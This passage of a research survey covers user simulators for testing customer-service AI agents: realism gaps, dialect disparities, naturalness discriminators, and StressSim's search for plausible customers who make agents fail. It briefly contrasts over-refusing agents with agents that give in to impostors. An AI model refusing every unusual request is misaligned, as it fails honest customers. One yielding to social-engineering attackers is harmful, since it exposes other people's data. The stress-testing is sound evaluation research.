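This problem affects comparisons between groups less, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The mismatch with simulated customers was also larger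 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2% and did not differ significantly.

The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They held the agent alone responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the customer alone responsible for 40.0%. For the human failures, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A robust agent should prevent many of the failures that customers cause, as Yusuf's agent could have done by asking what else he wanted to exchange.

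### Too polite and too informative

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They compared these people with 31 simulators on four dimensions of behaviour: style of communication, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer handles uncertainty and clarification, and how they react to errors. Each dimension combines several simple measures. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

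100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

When GPT-4o simulated a customer, 49.0% of its messages contained polite words, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. It used three words or fewer in 1.0% of its messages, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives a score of 7.

The User-Sim Index averages the four dimensions with two other scores. One measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. The other measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

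In one pair of conversations, a human participant and a customer simulated by GPT-4o each tried to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the participant typed just a name and postcode. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and explained that it had forgotten the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns, and the person took eight. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The participant curtly said so, while the simulated customer apologised and told the agent to add bags to that booking.

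The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions, so a lower success rate does not necessarily mean that a simulator is realistic.

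Another limitation of the index is that its behaviour scores compare averages. If 15% of real customers were always polite and the rest never were, a simulator whose customers were all polite 15% of the time would get a perfect score for politeness. A simulator could therefore do well on the index without ever producing the rare customers who cause failures.

Even the human conversations may be easier than those with real customers. The participants were acting out someone else's problem, and an automatic check removed conversations with poor role-playing. In a trial on 51 conversations, this check rejected 15, including six that a researcher had judged acceptable. Like the games that Carroll and colleagues excluded, some of the rejected conversations may have reflected realistic behaviour, such as customers misreading their own paperwork.

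People also disagreed with the automatic reward. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. Customers cannot see the database, so they may be satisfied even if a refund went to the wrong card. The reward also does not measure whether they found the agent exhausting to deal with.

### Building more realistic users

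Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make some of its behaviour more realistic and some less. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But its share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

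Training simulators has worked better. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that training on 13 categories of realistic behaviour raised a simulator's User-Sim Index on τ-bench from 73.9 to 80.2. The new score is higher than the best of Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators, but still well below the human score.

*PRISM-X* (2026) reports a similar gap in everyday chat. Real users scored 7.28 for naturalness on a ten-point scale, while simulated users scored 2.27. Simulated users also flattered the assistant more and resembled one another far more than real users did. This lack of variety limits what a robustness test with simulated users can reveal, however many conversations it includes.

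Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying the whole task and for producing output that a discriminator classified as human. They retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on real and simulated conversations.

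In the evaluation of UserLM-2.0, a conversation counts as valid if it covers at least 80% of the task, ends properly, avoids basic errors such as copying out the instruction, and passes a naturalness test. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best simulator released earlier and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol prompted to play a user. Of the real conversations, 80.2% were valid. Part of the difference is that real users reveal less of the task at the start. Their first message conveyed 56% of it on average, while two assistants prompted to play users conveyed between 70% and 77%.

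The choice of naturalness measure mattered a great deal. The next table shows how often simulators trained with different rewards passed the naturalness test.

| Naturalness reward during training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Retrained discriminator | 71.8% |
| None | 42.0% |
| Language-model judge that compares pairs of conversations | 24.5% |
| Language-model judge that gives a score from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
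| Discriminator trained only once | 11.3% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards made the simulator less natural than it was without one. With the fixed discriminator, the simulator converged on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that that particular discriminator misclassified as real. This supports He and colleagues' decision to keep training the discriminator alongside the adversarial patient in RIGID.

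The test is lenient, though, because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors rates it as at least 50% likely to be human. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's conversations could still easily distinguish them from real ones, giving them an average probability of 9.4% of being real, compared with 96.4% for real conversations.

### Searching for the most difficult plausible customer

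Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, introduced StressSim, which searches for customers who make a particular agent fail at a particular task. One language model plans the customer's next move by following a written prompt, and another turns the plan into a message. The search changes only the prompt, and scores it by the average of

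−(share of sub-tasks completed) − β · (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

A conversation is valid if the customer conveys all necessary information and a language-model judge finds the customer natural, consistent, not too repetitive, and genuinely trying to reach the goal. In each round, a language model rewrites the most damaging prompts using records of the conversations they produced. The search uses up to 20 conversations per task.

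Sharma and colleagues set β to 5. The first term ranges only from −1 to 0, so even the most harmful invalid conversation scores worse than a harmless valid one, and the penalty works almost like a fixed limit.

The optimised customers considerably lowered the success rates of models from 2026. On the shop tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate on a single attempt fell from 48.0% to 33.2%, and its pass^4 from 29.6% to 11.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 58.8% to 38.4% on a single attempt, and from 32.0% to 10.0% on pass^4. The paper's headline losses of 62% and 69% are relative drops in pass^4, and single-attempt success fell by about a third. The researchers ran all the agents with low reasoning effort, so the same models might do better at a higher setting.

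Prompts optimised against two other models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-Sol. Its weaknesses were specific to it, and a fixed list of difficult behaviours might have missed them. But the search also missed some weaknesses. On MultiWOZ, all three agents tested had a lower pass^4 with customers who made Shim and colleagues' hand-written unavailable requests than with StressSim's customers. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 16% with the hand-written requests and 62% with StressSim's customers, although 98% of the conversations with hand-written requests were valid at the first attempt.

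The most common tactic the search found was to hold back a detail until a certain stage of the conversation. About 8% of the prompts for τ-bench exploited the order of actions, so that an early step blocked a later one. Yusuf did the same by accident when he left the thermostat until last.

### A frontier for conversation

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have drawn a natural-adversarial frontier for conversation. The closest work is a plot by Sharma and colleagues of each simulator's harm against its goal alignment, which is the share of its conversations that were valid at the first attempt. StressSim had the highest average on both axes, so the plot shows no trade-off between them. A frontier also needs a graded measure of resemblance to people, and validity is a yes-or-no judgement about each conversation.

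The components for a frontier already exist. Reference data for general chat could come from WildChat, which had 199,249 conversations after Gul and colleagues removed toxic and single-message ones. But its users weren't customers with orders to change, and the assistant had no tools. Zhou and colleagues collected human conversations that involve the right tasks, but only about 500, and the participants were role-playing. A company could do better with records of its own customers, if it protected their privacy.

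The reference conversations also need to cover the same tasks as the simulated ones, or the discriminator may learn to recognise the task instead of the behaviour. One way to match the tasks is to use a simulator to replay real users' sessions and check whether each replay preserves the person's goals, constraints and persona, as in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026).

A retrained discriminator is the best available measure of naturalness. Gul and colleagues gave theirs all the user's messages in order, so it can detect odd timing, which the discriminator for the itch-scratching robot could not. They left out the assistant's messages because differences in style between assistants revealed which conversations were simulated. For a frontier, leaving them out would also prevent the agent's strange replies from making the customer seem unnatural.

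People could check the discriminator's verdicts using the test in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), in which 360 people saw a user's history and two replies and had to pick the one the user had written. This is a better test than asking whether a message sounds natural, because people may have a narrow idea of a typical customer. Sharma and colleagues' judge mostly agreed with two human annotators about naturalness, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.73 with one and 0.97 with the other. But the annotators had the same written criteria as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the criteria correctly but doesn't show that the simulated customers resembled real ones.

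Researchers could draw the curve by keeping the rule that the customer must pursue the assigned goal and running StressSim's search with several different penalties for unnaturalness. Testing six penalties on 50 tasks, with 20 conversations per task at each penalty, would require 6,000 conversations for each agent. At the roughly $0.61 per conversation that Yao and colleagues paid in 2024, that would cost about $3,700, plus the cost of the discriminators, so money is not the main obstacle.

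A harder problem is deciding whose conversations go into the reference set. If few of them come from speakers of African American Vernacular English, the dialect will count as unnatural, just as a tremor can count as unnatural for a care robot. A developer might then ignore failures with these speakers, whom Seshadri and colleagues found the agent already served worse. Separate reference sets would help here too.

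### Difficult customers and attackers

Difficult customers want something the shop is willing to provide, whereas attackers want something it should refuse, such as a stranger's order details or a refund they are not owed. Sharma and colleagues exclude attackers from their search, and there are good reasons to test the two groups separately.

An attacker does not share the agent's goal, so planning for the worst case makes sense, as it does in competitive games. Attackers look for weaknesses and can reuse a successful message thousands of times. How rare that message is among ordinary customers therefore matters little, and a frontier based on naturalness would make the agent seem safer than it is. With difficult customers, by contrast, the frequency of a behaviour largely determines how many people the agent will fail.

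Attackers and difficult customers also call for different responses. An agent that refused every unusual request would pass a test with attackers and fail one with difficult customers, while an agent that gave in to everyone would do the reverse. A single score combining the two tests would hide which one the agent failed.

But an honest customer and an impostor can use the same words. Yusuf declined to give his email address and offered his name and postcode instead, and someone who had found the label from his parcel could have done the same. The shop couldn't tell them apart by any measure of naturalness, so it has to decide what proof of identity is enough and accept that a stricter rule will turn away some honest customers.

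Training an agent to be patient with angry people who hold back details may also make it easier to deceive. Shim and colleagues measured only how often their retrained agents completed the task, so a developer who follows their approach should repeat any tests with attackers after retraining.
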